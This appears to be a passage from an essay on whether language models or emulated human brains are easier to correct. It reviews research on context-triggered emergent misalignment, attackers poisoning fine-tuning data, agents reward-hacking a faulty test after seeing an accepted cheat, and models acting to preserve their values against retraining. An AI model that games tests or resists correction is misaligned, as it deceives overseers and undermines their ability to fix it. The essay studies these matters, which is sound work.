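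The cue need not involve code. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model behaved well when a user was bored on a road trip, but gave misaligned answers 8.7 percent of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip. They also trained GPT-4.1 on the data from the earlier comparison, in which users asked for flawed code for good reasons. It gave misaligned answers 7.1 percent of the time when a question came with similar remarks about preparing a class, so the original comparison had missed some of the misalignment.

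Such a model has learned to behave differently on different kinds of prompt. It is not necessarily hiding anything, though it may look like the prisoners who complied without conviction. A developer who saw only the first column of the table would still be badly misled.

Attempts to block the villain persona during training have had mixed results. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes penalising the features involved while the model learned from bad data. This worked at first, but the misalignment gradually returned with longer training, apparently because the network developed another way of producing it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports more success with removing the relevant activity altogether, which still worked after a second pass through the data.

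The repair may have been so easy because OpenAI had already trained GPT-4o extensively to behave well. The 6,000 bad examples probably suppressed that training without erasing it. In this respect the model resembles the teacher whose urges disappeared when surgeons removed his tumour. We can infer much less from the 120 examples about how easily developers could instil good values in a model that had never had any.

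*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes putting models through repeated cycles of misalignment and repair. Whether the models changed depended heavily on minor features of the training text, and measurements inside the networks did not reliably track the changes in behavior. The paper suggests that some reported misalignment may come from quirks of the data and the tests. If so, some of these experiments changed the model's internals less than its answers suggest.

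### Earlier dispositions that come back

A model can also move back towards the behaviour it learned in its earliest training. Ji, Wang and colleagues call this elasticity in *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024). They trained two small models on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of safe answers, then on between 100 and 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with the most safe training behaved best at first but deteriorated fastest once the unsafe examples began. The decline then slowed, which Ji and colleagues take as a sign that the models were getting close to their original behaviour.

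They compare the model to two springs joined end to end. Pulling on the pair stretches the weaker spring more, and a small dataset acts like a weak spring. For a small disturbance, the relation is roughly:

(loss of fit to fine-tuning data) / (loss of fit to original data) ≈ (size of original data) / (size of fine-tuning data)

Suppose a model learned from 10 trillion tokens of ordinary text and then from 10 billion tokens of good conduct. Because the first dataset is 1,000 times larger, further training on something else would disturb the good conduct about 1,000 times as much as it would disturb what the model learned from the ordinary text. This estimate depends on an assumption about the statistics of text that Ji and colleagues say needs more study.

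The rebound was stronger in larger models and in models that had read more text. However, the largest model in that comparison had only 7 billion weights, and deliberate training on unsafe answers would make almost any model worse. The experiments suggest that a company that adapts a leading model for its own purposes should check whether the model still behaves well afterward. They don't show that such a model would lose its good conduct through ordinary use, which doesn't change the weights. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) suggests that the riskiest training examples are those whose answers differ most from what the well-behaved model would have written.

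Tice and colleagues ran a more realistic test of how long early dispositions last. They added stories about well-behaved AIs to the initial training text of some models, then gave all their models the same further training, with more than two million example conversations and 270,000 comparisons of answers. The researchers then told the models to be helpful, harmless and honest. Models trained on the stories chose the bad option 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for those trained initially on only ordinary text.

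Models trained early on extra stories about misbehaving AIs also ended up better behaved than those given ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that later training may correct a fault more easily when the model has already been trained on many examples of it. So early training matters, but developers can't assume that a model will revert to what it learned first.

Training sometimes fails to change a model's values because it does little to favor different ones. *Value Drifts* (2025) traced models' positions on value-laden questions through training and found that these were largely set when the models learned to imitate example answers. Later training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers barely changed them, because both answers in widely used datasets expressed much the same values. When the researchers made the two answers differ more in their values, the same method could override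 what the model had learned from the examples.

### When a teammate cheats

A model's behavior can also change a lot while its weights stay the same. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault.

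Seven percent of the agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then let agents see a record of their teammates' work. Four percent cheated when the record showed only honest work, compared with 94 percent when it showed that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the result.

The agents may have taken the acceptance as permission. When lone agents were told that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. A new employee who sees the boss approve a shortcut might also conclude that the rule against it isn't serious, and Vaid cites research showing that people break rules more readily when they see others do so with approval. But permission can't be the whole explanation, because 82 percent of agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record still cheated after an honest teammate posted a warning that named the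 faulty test and repeated the rule. The agents could also learn from the record how to pass a test that no honest solution could pass.

The effect carried over to new work, but the habit seems to have lasted only about as long as the conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated again on a different problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, it cheated 39 percent of the time.

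For most of the models Vaid tested, obeying the rule looks more like a default than a lasting priority. Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat, which shows that seeing others cheat doesn't lead every language model to do the same. It doesn't show that Claude models are generally more honest, since Vaid mentions another study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. Vaid's results are also limited to programming problems with a single faulty test.

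### Easy to correct, easy to corrupt

If a developer can repair a model with 120 examples, someone else can probably damage it with a few thousand. Wang and colleagues warn that an attacker could slip bad examples into the data a company uses for fine-tuning. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable computers can retrain the model, and the developer can't take the weights back.

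Making a model's values harder to change would hinder a thief who wanted to alter them, but also a developer who later discovered a mistake in them. Pressman's critic suspects that instilling values firmly conflicts with keeping a model open to correction. The critic also notes that most people's values would not survive direct tampering either, so it may be unfair to demand this of a machine.

A model might also resist correction through its own actions. *Utility Engineering* (2025) found that larger models gave answers less favourable to future changes in their values, but found no sign that they actively resisted such changes. In other research, some models have acted to keep their existing values during training.

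*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) explains why a half-trained AI might do this. If it has learned a slightly wrong goal, further training will make it pursue that goal less, which is a loss by its current standards. Hudson proposes giving the AI a different goal. It first predicts how much reward each action would bring if it could prevent updates without any penalty, then pursues that predicted reward without planning further ahead. Blocking an update would then gain it nothing. The method worked in simple simulated worlds, and in language models when Hudson described the goal in a prompt.

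Hudson's AI is meant to accept changes only through designated channels. This would be ideal if the AI controlled access to its own weights, but it usually doesn't. Someone who has stolen the weights can run gradient descent on them whether or not the model is meant to accept the changes. To keep a model easy for its developer to correct and hard for others to corrupt, the developer has to guard the weights. This works only as long as the weights stay secure, and it doesn't protect against a developer with bad intentions.

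Human values are harder to change than a network's, which makes them harder both to correct and to corrupt. The stubbornness that makes a cruel man hard to reform also helped protect American prisoners in Korea from becoming Communists. Whether such resistance is better depends on whether the values are right. If a developer were certain that a model's values were good, it would make sense to fix them as firmly as possible, but with any serious doubt, it is safer to keep them changeable and protect the weights.

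Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported in November that many staff no longer believe their companies' most powerful unreleased models can be released safely, according to more than two dozen sources. Their doubts are partly about how powerful the models are, not only about what the models value. But the companies' ability to retrain their models whenever they like has not been enough to reassure these employees.

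## Whether an emulated brain could be retrained or edited

Operators could copy and reset an emulated brain much as they do a language model, but it would still learn as biological brains do, through processes nobody designed.

### What emulation removes and what it leaves

Suppose researchers have emulated the man who steals from shops, and they want the emulation to care about what shopkeepers lose. Some of the obstacles to correcting the living man exist because he is biological, and the emulation would not have them. The other obstacles come from how brains are organised, and they would remain because the emulation copies that organisation.

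| Obstacle in a living person | Comes from | What emulation does about it |
|---|---|---|
| There is only one of him | Flesh | Operators can copy him |
| Nobody can undo a failed treatment | Flesh | They can restore an earlier state |
| Drugs and electrodes affect many cells at once | Flesh | They can change any single connection |
| Each trial takes weeks or years | Flesh | They can run many trials at once, at a price |
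| Nobody knows which connections hold a value | Organisation | Still unknown, but much easier to study |
| The brain learns while it acts | Organisation | They can pause learning for a test, but not for good |
| No error signal shows how to change each connection | Organisation | Nothing, unless engineers can compute one |

Locating a person's honesty in the brain would be far easier in an emulation than in a patient. Zanichelli and colleagues describe operations in which surgeons recorded up to about 100 neurons at once from a single probe, usually for 10 to 20 minutes. In an emulation, researchers could record all 86 billion neurons for as long as they could pay for the computing. They could present the thief with the same unattended jacket a thousand times, with small variations, and compare the recordings from when he took it with those from when he left it.

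A trait such as dishonesty or vindictiveness might have no particular location in an emulated brain. A vindictive man's wish for revenge probably depends on his memories of old injuries, his beliefs about the people who caused them, how easily he gets angry, and years of practice at holding grudges. An editor who reduced only his anger would leave the memories and beliefs that give him reasons to be angry.

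### How far emulation has come

Nobody is close to emulating a human. The largest piece of human brain that researchers have imaged finely enough to show its synapses, the junctions where one brain cell signals to another, is about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 percent of the whole brain. People had fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells when Zanichelli and colleagues wrote their report. At current speeds, imaging a whole human brain within ten years would take about 30,000 electron microscopes, and the process would destroy the brain. Expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue until light microscopes can resolve synapses, also destroys the brain but may be cheaper. A one-year scan by this method would cost about $4 billion, according to a rough estimate from 2026.

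Simulations with as many neurons as a human brain exist, but they don't reproduce any particular person's brain. One of the largest, the Digital Twin Brain, had 86 billion simplified neurons and ran on about 14,000 chips, at least 65 times slower than real time. Its developers used brain scans to estimate how many cells each small region contained and how likely any two regions were to be connected. They then assigned the individual connections at random, based on those probabilities.

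Work on flies is much further along. In September 2026 a team led from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute published the first complete wiring diagram of an adult male fruit fly's central nervous system, including the nerve cord that links the brain to the body. Within days, people were posting videos that appeared to show the fly's brain playing computer games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined the demonstrations whose code he could find. Most lacked a complete loop from sensing to moving. The creator of the best-known one said it had learned one music track and couldn't play others.

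Mineault states that nobody has uploaded a fly. The wiring diagram of the fly's brain gives the number of synapses between each pair of neurons, but not how strong or how fast each synapse is, or how each cell responds to its inputs. Modellers have to guess these properties or fit them to data.

More careful work has connected the diagram to a simulated body. 许 (2026), in *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动*, reports on a model that researchers presented at a neuroscience conference in November. They linked each of the fly's 96 leg muscles to the neurons that contract it, and thousands of bristles and other sensors to the neurons that carry their signals. When they prompted the digital fly to walk left or right, certain neurons running down from the brain became active in much the same pattern as in living flies. When they switched on those neurons as the fly walked forward, it turned. Intervening in a simulated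 nervous system can therefore change behavior as intended, at least for a simple movement such as turning.

### Why most brain models cannot learn

A brain's plasticity rules describe how its connections change with experience. In the simplest rule, a synapse grows stronger if the sending cell fires a few hundredths of a second before the receiving cell, and weaker if the order is reversed. Real synapses also respond to how often the cells fire, whether they fire in bursts, and how much calcium flows in. Changes that last for days involve long chains of chemical reactions and the growth or loss of whole synapses.

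To work out these rules, researchers would like to examine the same synapse in an intact brain before and after the brain learns something. But the microscopes that show synapses in enough detail work on dead tissue, so they can show a synapse at only one point in time. Researchers can measure neurons in a dish repeatedly, but those neurons may not behave much like neurons in a brain.

Most modellers therefore leave out long-term learning. Zanichelli and colleagues left it out of both models they used to estimate the resources needed to run a human brain, and they point out that such an emulation could not form new memories. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, a web summary of the report (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), lists the minimum requirements for an emulation, which include nearly all the neurons, an accurate wiring diagram and several types of cell, but not the ability to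 learn.

A frozen emulation of the thief might behave like him for seconds or minutes. It would be easy to correct in one respect, because any change engineers made to its connections would stay exactly as they left it. But nobody could teach it anything, or find out whether its new concern for shopkeepers would last through a month of unpaid bills. To behave as the man would over weeks and years, an emulation has to learn, so it would keep changing after the correction. Because people's existing values affect what they notice and remember, an incomplete correction might slowly undo itself.

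### Digital drugs

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom suggested adjusting an emulation's motives with the digital equivalent of drugs, which he called "emulation modulation." An operator would change the numbers that set how strongly simulated receptors respond, and could limit the change to one brain region or cell type. The effect could start and stop within a second. If the bookkeeper with Parkinson's disease had been an emulation, his doctor could have given him digital dopamine only in the circuits that control movement, and he might never have started playing slot machines online.

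A digital drug would work only if the simulation had realistic receptors for it to act on. Most current models lack them, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. Besides dopamine and serotonin, the brain uses hundreds of small signalling proteins, and researchers can track only a few of them in a living animal.

Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on Bostrom's book, had a more basic objection. Bostrom listed emulation modulation alongside other ways of giving a machine values, but Grace thought the others aimed for far greater precision. Their designers worry about subtle mistakes that would matter only in unusual situations. Grace doubted that a virtual drug could move someone from a slightly wrong idea of human happiness to a truer one. Anyone who could make such a drug would probably understand values well enough to have solved most of the problem already.

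This objection is hard to answer if the emulation will become much more powerful than everyone else, because even a slight error in its values could be disastrous. The objection is weaker when the aim is modest, such as making a violent man slower to lose his temper. A digital drug might well do that, but some real treatments already do, and the man may still think his wife should obey him.

It is also unclear whether an edit would affect only the neurons it targeted. The model in *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* divides the fly brain's activity among small, independent groups of neurons, and stimulating one group has little effect on the rest. If human brains worked like this, an editor could contain the damage from a mistake. But other analyses of the fly's wiring have found short paths between almost any two neurons, and the paper leaves the question of how far signals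 spread to future experiments. Weighing a stranger's loss against one's own gain probably draws on memory, emotion and language together, so a circuit isolated enough to edit safely may not be able to hold a value on its own.

One member of Grace's reading group worried that brains are robust only against the problems animals face, such as ageing and injury. Brains were under no evolutionary pressure to withstand someone doubling the strength of one receptor in one region, and nobody knows what most such changes would do.

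### Trial and error on copies

People bred wolves into dogs without knowing any genetics, by keeping the animals whose behaviour they liked. Researchers could select among copies of an emulation in the same way. They would save the thief's state, make 100 copies with a different adjustment in each, and let every copy live for a while in a simulated town. Then they would keep the copy that treated shopkeepers best without changing much in other ways, and repeat the process with that copy.

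The rough 2026 estimate gives an idea of the price. A human brain has about 170 trillion synapses, and just holding their current state in memory would take around 20,000 H100s, a type of chip common in AI data centres. At $2 per chip-hour, the emulation costs $40,000 an hour to run. The same chips might run it at up to five times normal speed, which would bring the cost down to $8,000 per subjective hour, meaning an hour as the emulated person experiences it. If each copy gets ten days:

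100 copies × 10 days × 24 hours = 24,000 subjective hours

24,000 × $8,000 = $192 million

24,000 × $40,000 = $960 million

That pays for one round of the search. Running all the copies at once would take 2 million chips. Storing a copy of the thief is cheap by comparison, at about $40,000 a month.

Fine-tuning a language model costs almost nothing by comparison. Kutasov and colleagues nearly eliminated harmful choices with about 3 million tokens of ethical advice. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, so training a model with 70 billion weights on that much text could take about one chip-hour and cost around $2. Writing the examples and testing the result would cost far more than the training, but still a tiny fraction of $192 million. The 20,000 chip-hours that Tice and colleagues needed to train a small model from scratch would run the emulation for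 one hour at normal speed.

Several changes in the assumptions would make the search cheaper:

| Assumption | Cost of one round |
|---|---|
| 100 copies for ten days each | $192 million to $960 million |
| Half as many chips per copy | $96 million to $480 million |
| Stop the 90 least promising copies after one day | $36 million to $182 million |
| Stop every copy after one day | $19 million to $96 million |
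| Compress the emulation to a thousandth of its running cost | $0.2 million to $1 million |

Stopping the worst copies early saves computing time, but it favours changes that work at once over those that take a week. Stopping every copy after a day would leave almost no evidence that a change lasts. Using half as many chips means deleting more of the weakest synapses. Nobody has tried this in a detailed brain simulation, and it might remove some of what makes the thief who he is.

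Compression would save the most computing. Some researchers think that the brain's useful work needs about a thousandth of the computing that a detailed simulation does, so engineers might train a smaller neural network to imitate the emulation. The smaller network could probably copy the person's next few seconds of behaviour. It is much less certain that it would change its mind as he would over several months, and the researchers would then be correcting something closer to the language model trained on a diary.

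Chips will also get cheaper. But the estimate could be far too low, because nobody knows how much biological detail an emulation needs. Estimates for the human brain in the main technical study of the subject, published in 2008, range from 10^15 to 10^30 operations a second. If the true figure is near the top of that range, no plausible saving would make the search affordable.

A hundred copies also can't explore very much. *Jaxley* (Deistler, Kadhim and colleagues, 2025) compared gradient descent with a genetic algorithm, a form of automated trial and error that combines and varies the best candidates so far. Each method adjusted 1,390 settings in a model of a single neuron to make its behavior match a target. Gradient descent came close within 100 rounds, while the genetic algorithm's error was still about a hundred times larger after 500. Trial and error would therefore suit a search over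 a few dozen settings, such as the doses of digital drugs, but the result could be no more precise than the drugs.

The thief must have agreed to the scan, or at least learned of it, so every copy would wake up suspecting that the unattended jacket was a test. Each of the 99 rejected copies might also be a person with some claim not to be switched off.

### Gradient descent through a simulated brain

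A brain has no known way of working out how each of its connections should change to make its owner kinder, but engineers might be able to work this out for an emulated brain. The simulation moves forward in tiny steps, and if its equations are smooth, engineers can use calculus to find how a small change in any connection would alter the next step. Backpropagation, which developers use to train language models, can combine these effects across steps to give a gradient for every connection at once.

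Jaxley, Deistler and colleagues' simulator, computes the gradients needed to train models of realistic neurons with branches and ion channels. On a network of 2,000 neurons and a million synapses, it took 21 seconds to simulate a fifth of a second of activity and 144 seconds to compute the gradient for 3.2 million settings. Estimating that gradient by changing one setting at a time and rerunning the simulation would have taken more than two years. *A differentiable brain simulator bridging brain simulation and brain-inspired computing* (2023) introduced BrainPy, another simulator that supports this kind of training.

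So far, researchers have trained such networks to do fairly simple tasks. Deistler and colleagues trained a network of 20 simulated neurons to judge whether the average of a noisy half-second signal was positive or negative, and it was right 99.9 percent of the time. A larger network, with about 106,000 adjustable settings, learned to recognise handwritten digits with 94 percent accuracy.

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, used the wiring of a real fly brain to model 45,669 neurons in the visual system. They trained the model to detect motion in film clips, without using any recordings of brain activity. Experiments had already established whether each of 32 cell types responds more to brightening or to darkening. Taken together, the ten best trained models correctly predicted the response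 of all 32.

That impressive result depended on assuming that all cells of one type behave alike, which left Lappalainen and colleagues only 734 numbers to adjust for 1.5 million connections. Nobody could correct the thief this way, because the differences that make him a thief and his sister honest are presumably between cells of the same type. The 50 training runs also produced a variety of settings, although the models did the task about equally well. Someone retraining a person would want the settings that change him least, but couldn't identify them from success at the task.

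Cho, Kang and Kim (2026), in *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks*, went further and trained all 25.6 million connections in the new male fly diagram. The network learned to add numbers with totals up to 100, and got 93 percent of unfamiliar sums right. Accuracy fell to 68 percent when they shuffled the wiring but kept each neuron's number of connections, so the arrangement of a fly's brain seems to help even with arithmetic. But they set new strengths for every connection before training, so the network started with a fly's layout but none of its dispositions, and training it was more like raising a new animal than reforming an existing one.

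Training can also produce the right behaviour from a brain whose wiring is unsuited to it. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) describes using rewards to train a network with a fly's wiring to move a simulated fly's body. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) report doing something similar with the wiring of a roundworm, which has no legs. An extra network learned to translate the worm's signals into leg movements, and the simulated fly walked very realistically. Brunton and colleagues call the result biologically meaningless and offer it as a warning. The warning also applies to correcting an emulation, because an emulated thief who starts returning wallets may do so for reasons unrelated to the wallets' owners.

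### Why a value is a harder target

Gradient descent needs a loss to reduce. The loss is easy to define for motion in an animated film because the animation software records exactly how everything moved. For a simulated fly's walking, researchers can compare its leg movements with those of real flies. A loss for a person's values is harder to define because there is no comparable record of how much someone ought to care about, for example, shopkeepers.

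Researchers could write scenes instead, as developers do for language models. In one, a cashier hands the thief too much change, and the loss is low if he returns the extra. Gradient descent would make whatever adjustments reduce the loss most quickly. He might come to care about the cashier, but he might also become afraid of cashiers, lose interest in money, or develop a twitch that opens his hand.

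An emulation offers some protection against this. Engineers could freeze the regions that control speech and movement, so that training has to change other regions instead. They could run an unedited copy alongside and penalise any difference in how the two behave in unrelated situations, much as direct preference optimisation uses a frozen copy of a language model. They could also test the edited emulation on scenes that weren't used in training.

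The length of the simulation is a bigger problem. Deistler and colleagues fitted recordings of up to one second and say that much longer simulations are difficult. Jaxley takes 40,000 steps for each simulated second, so a minute would need 2.4 million. Gradients tend to explode or vanish over long simulations, and for a model of the retina the researchers had to cut off the gradient calculation every 50 milliseconds. Their small memory network also became chaotic when they strengthened its connections. In a chaotic system, a tiny change soon leads to large differences, and the gradient is no longer useful for training.

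If someone solved these problems, the price of computing gradients might be reasonable. In Jaxley, computing a gradient takes between 3 and 20 times as much computation as running the simulation. If that held for a whole human brain, computing the gradient for a one-minute scene would cost between $400 and about $13,000, and a thousand scenes would cost between $400,000 and $13 million. That is much less than the cost of one round of trial and error with 100 copies, and each scene would show which way to change every connection.

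Fine-tuning still might not work as well on an emulated brain as it does on language models. In a language model, it often seems to select a character that the model learned from its training text, which may be why a few thousand examples can change so much. The thief has met honest people and can imagine how they think, but he has spent his life acting as himself. If his brain contains no honest character for fine-tuning to select, gradient descent would have to build one, and nobody knows how many scenes that would take.

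### Would a brain be easier to correct than an unfamiliar network?

Engineers would at least have existing neuroscience to build on. Neuroscientists have spent more than a century learning which parts of the human brain are involved in fear, reward, memory and planning, and these are in roughly the same places in everyone. Much of what they have learned from patients would apply to an emulation from the start. With complete access to read and change the emulation's activity, engineers could also test ideas that no ethics committee would let them try on a patient.

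Some methods used on language models should also work on an emulated brain. While the thief shops, researchers could steer his brain activity towards the pattern that goes with his more honest moments. This needs neither a gradient nor the plasticity rules. Parts of the brain's code may also be readable, since Zanichelli and colleagues describe recordings from three patients in which single neurons in the front of the brain responded to particular word meanings. If the plasticity rules were right, engineers could also use the brain's own learning, for instance by triggering its reward signals whenever he thought about the shopkeeper, which would be much more precise than a teacher's praise.

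These are good reasons to expect an emulation to be easier to change than a living person, but weaker reasons to expect it to be easier to change than a language model. Neuroscientists can locate mostly perception, movement and drives, and they have never had complete access to even one human brain. Interpretability researchers have had complete access to neural networks for years, and they still can't find a value and edit it reliably.

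The emulation might also go wrong without being edited. People who lose a lot of brain tissue to injury or surgery can often still think and talk. Yet a common antidepressant alters people's emotional responses, and a sedative such as Valium can stop them from forming memories, although neither drug initially changes the brain's wiring. So if engineers got the wiring right but the chemistry slightly wrong, the emulated person might seem normal in a first conversation and then change over the following weeks, like someone taking an untested drug.

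Zanichelli and colleagues relay the argument that a faithful emulation may also need to simulate hormones and other chemicals from the rest of the body, because a person's temperament and drives depend on them. Others reply that people lose limbs and organs without becoming someone else. That is true, but a man whose simulated testosterone was twice the correct level might have a shorter temper than he had in life.

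If small chemical errors can alter a personality, personalities are easy to change, but not necessarily easy to improve. It would also be harder to diagnose the cause of a bad trait. Suppose the emulated man is vindictive. If the cause is a faulty plasticity rule, engineers should fix the rule, and he may recover as completely as the teacher did when surgeons removed his tumour. If he was always vindictive, the rule is fine, and adjusting it would add a second fault. Engineers would naturally want to compare him with the original to find out, but the scan will have destroyed the original's brain.

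## Choosing, restoring or replacing a flawed emulation

If an emulated person would be harder to correct than a language model, that is a reason to entrust human values to language models instead. The argument goes:

1. Whatever system first carries human values and holds real power will have some flaws.
2. A carrier that people can correct is safer than one they can't.
3. Developers can correct language models more reliably than they could correct emulated people.
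4. So language models are the better carriers.

The conclusion also depends on how serious the initial flaws are. A mind that is hard to correct might be a better choice than an easily corrected one with more dangerous flaws. Similarly, parents might prefer a careful grandmother who never takes advice to a babysitter who always takes it but is careless with matches.

Most defenders of emulation deny that a faithful copy of a decent person would have flaws that need correcting (premise 1). Some also think that a brain would be easier to correct than a neural network if we had complete access to it (premise 3). The economist Robin Hanson in effect questions premise 2, since he thinks good laws matter more than good values.

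### Dearnaley's case against uploads

Roger Dearnaley points out in *3. Uploading* (2023) that even Stalin had human values, so having them doesn't make someone good for other humans. Ordinary people are much better than Stalin, but they still put themselves first often enough that societies need locks and police. Dearnaley thinks an AI with great power would have to want nothing for itself and care only about the people it serves, which is more selfless than even very good parents are. An uploaded person would be as selfish as before, and might also be able to think faster, copy themselves and merge with the copies.

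Dearnaley says that making an uploaded person selfless is technically harder than making an AI selfless, with "a political nightmare bolted on top," because all the uploaded people would have to agree to it. Dearnaley doesn't explain in detail why it is technically harder, but a simulated brain lacks a practical training signal, which is a good reason to think so. One reader disagreed, arguing that neuroscientists with full access to an emulation could make it far better aligned than a relatively unknown neural network. The reader called this dystopian and would accept it only if humanity's survival were at stake.

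Language models have human faults too. In *Why Aligning an LLM is Hard, and How to Make it Easier*, Dearnaley says that they pick up deceit, greed and power-seeking from the text they learn to predict. Dearnaley proposes adding perhaps a trillion tokens of text in which humans have ordinary desires and AIs want only what is good for humans. If the humans in that text were selfless too, the model would not understand real people. An experiment by Tice and colleagues, which used far less text, suggests that this approach can work, at least on multiple-choice questions. It can't be used on an emulation, because nobody can change the past of the person who was scanned.

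*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo, also favours language models. It predicts that emulations will arrive after AI has matched human abilities. By then, according to the memo, developers will have seen much more of what happens inside language models and put far more work into designing, aligning and testing them. The memo also expresses doubt that even a perfect copy of a trustworthy person would stay trustworthy in circumstances no human has faced, such as waking up as software that other people can copy or switch off.

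The memo is probably right about testing. But operators could read an emulation's activity as completely as a language model's, so language models are easier to inspect mainly because people have had more practice with them. The testing still has not reassured many employees of the AI companies.

Max Schons, who helped write the State of Brain Emulation report, recalls in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* that he took up the subject mainly to reduce the risks of AI. He thought AI models built on human brains might share more of our values, but he is now less certain of that.

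### Why a faithful copy might need no correction

Suppose researchers scan a woman's brain and run the copy faster than she can think. The copy is more capable than she is, but it loves the same people and wants the same things. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* treats this as proof that something can be more capable than a person and still share her goals. The essay also suggests that uploading may be essentially the only way to achieve this.

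The proposer is confident that a typical emulation would care at least a little about its original, and would protect her if it became very powerful. The proposer thinks near-perfect agreement would hold for some people but not others. Torture could turn a copy against its original, and so could running it 10,000 times faster than everyone else until it went insane. Even without such treatment, the copy would tend to drift away from her over time unless it kept studying her.

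This weakens premise 1 less than it seems to, because Dearnaley and the proposer mean different things by a flaw. The proposer doesn't believe in "human values" in general and wants each emulation to share the values of one person. Both could agree about what a faithful copy of Stalin would do, but the proposer would find no flaw in it, while Dearnaley would consider it flawed because it would be a disaster for everyone else.

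An accurate copy of a selfish person might compete with him. If a thief wants a jacket for himself, his copy would want it for itself. The proposer accepts that values centred on one particular person may not carry over to an emulation.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described using emulations for what he called augmentation, which means starting with a mind whose motives are already acceptable and making it more capable. According to the reading-group notes in *Superintelligence 14*, emulations would probably have human desires, "at least at the start." An objection in the 2026 memo is that making someone much smarter would be a far bigger change than the small chemical ones that can already alter personality. Anna Salamon, who favours emulation as a route to safe AI, concedes in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI* that once people start editing brains, they "can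 become inhuman fast." If the main attraction of an emulation is that it already has a decent person's values, operators have good reason to look for remedies that don't alter its brain.

### Five alternatives to editing

| Method | Flaws it can fix | Flaws it can't fix |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing whom to scan | Cruelty or dishonesty that shows in ordinary life | Faults that only power brings out, scanning errors, later drift |
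| Restoring a saved state | Drift, failed edits, the effects of bad experiences | Anything already wrong when operators saved it |
| Keeping the best copies | Faults that experience cures in at least one copy | Faults that remain in every copy |
| Laws and surroundings | Harmful conduct, and some faults that bad surroundings cause | Bad values in someone too powerful to police |
| Training a network to imitate the emulation, then fine-tuning it | Perhaps most faults that appear in tests | Faults that take months or years to appear |

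Whether anyone may treat a person in these ways is a separate dispute.

### Choosing whom to scan

*Uploading Brain into Computer* (Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy, 2018) proposes a selection process modelled partly on how NASA chose astronauts. Volunteers from around the world would first send in basic information and a short essay. Those who passed would take a long series of personality tests, made a bit tedious on purpose to discourage people who weren't committed. The finalists would then live with one another and the researchers for as long as the project could afford. The researchers would exclude anyone with a conviction for violence, a significant brain injury or certain psychiatric diagnoses, as well as their own staff and relatives. These exclusions wouldn't rule out a shoplifter, though the final stage might reveal the behaviour.

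Choosing a good person is probably much easier than making someone good. Suppose researchers test 10,000 volunteers for concern for strangers and choose the highest scorer. If test scores correlate 0.5 with real concern, and both are normally distributed, the chosen person's real concern will on average be about 1.9 standard deviations above the volunteers' mean, around the 97th percentile. Deliberate attempts to change adults' values have typically shifted them by about half a standard deviation, often as measured only by a questionnaire. But if so many volunteers fake their answers that the correlation falls to 0.2, the advantage from choosing shrinks to about 0.8 standard deviations, around the 78th percentile.

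Volunteers would have strong reasons to fake, since Feygin and colleagues describe the prize as a form of immortality. Months of living together would help expose fakers, because it is hard to keep up an act for that long. The researchers also want candidates with high benevolence, universalism, achievement, self-direction and stimulation, the last three of which research has linked to satisfaction with life. Achievement is opposite benevolence and universalism in Schwartz's circle of values, so few people will rank all five highly, and the researchers would have to decide whether they prefer a kind candidate or a contented one.

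How a person behaves in a shared house doesn't show how they would behave with a thousand copies of themselves and no equals. Feygin and colleagues accept that the emulation might still turn out malevolent, and suggest scanning several people from different backgrounds. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* proposes choosing the first few groups for their philosophical competence. A critic in the discussion replied that such people are unrepresentative (they are much more likely to be atheists, for instance) and that power might corrupt them anyway.

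### Going back to a saved copy

Operators could save an emulation's state on its first day and restore it whenever something went wrong. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes how a government might do this routinely. Copies made from one saved state begin with the same motives and loyalties. The government could test that state thoroughly, staff a police force with copies of it, and replace each officer with a fresh copy before experience changed the officer's values.

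Restoring an emulation from its original scan would undo bitterness that it developed after a betrayal. It would not remove vindictiveness that the person already had when researchers scanned him, because every fresh copy would have the same grudges.

Restoring an emulation to an earlier state also erases whatever it has learned since. An emulated factory inspector who is reset every Friday to Monday's state will never get to know the factory. Shulman suggests saving a new state once a copy has learned what a task requires, but that state will also include anything else that changed during the learning. For jobs that take years to learn, operators would have to accept years of drift.

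A saved copy could also help people judge whether a change was an improvement, which is hard for the changed person because he already judges by his new values. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* points out that people could preserve whole minds and ask them about future choices. Operators could therefore wake the earlier copy, tell it what its successor now wants and ask what it thinks. They shouldn't always take its advice, since if the thief had come to care about shopkeepers, his earlier self might see that as weakness.

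### Keeping the copies that behave well

Operators could also search through copies without adjusting them, because copies diverge as they have different experiences. They could put 100 unedited copies of the thief in different simulated towns and keep those who became more considerate. In one town, he might get to know a shopkeeper who had lost her business to theft. This could work only if at least one town offered an experience that would make him care about shopkeepers.

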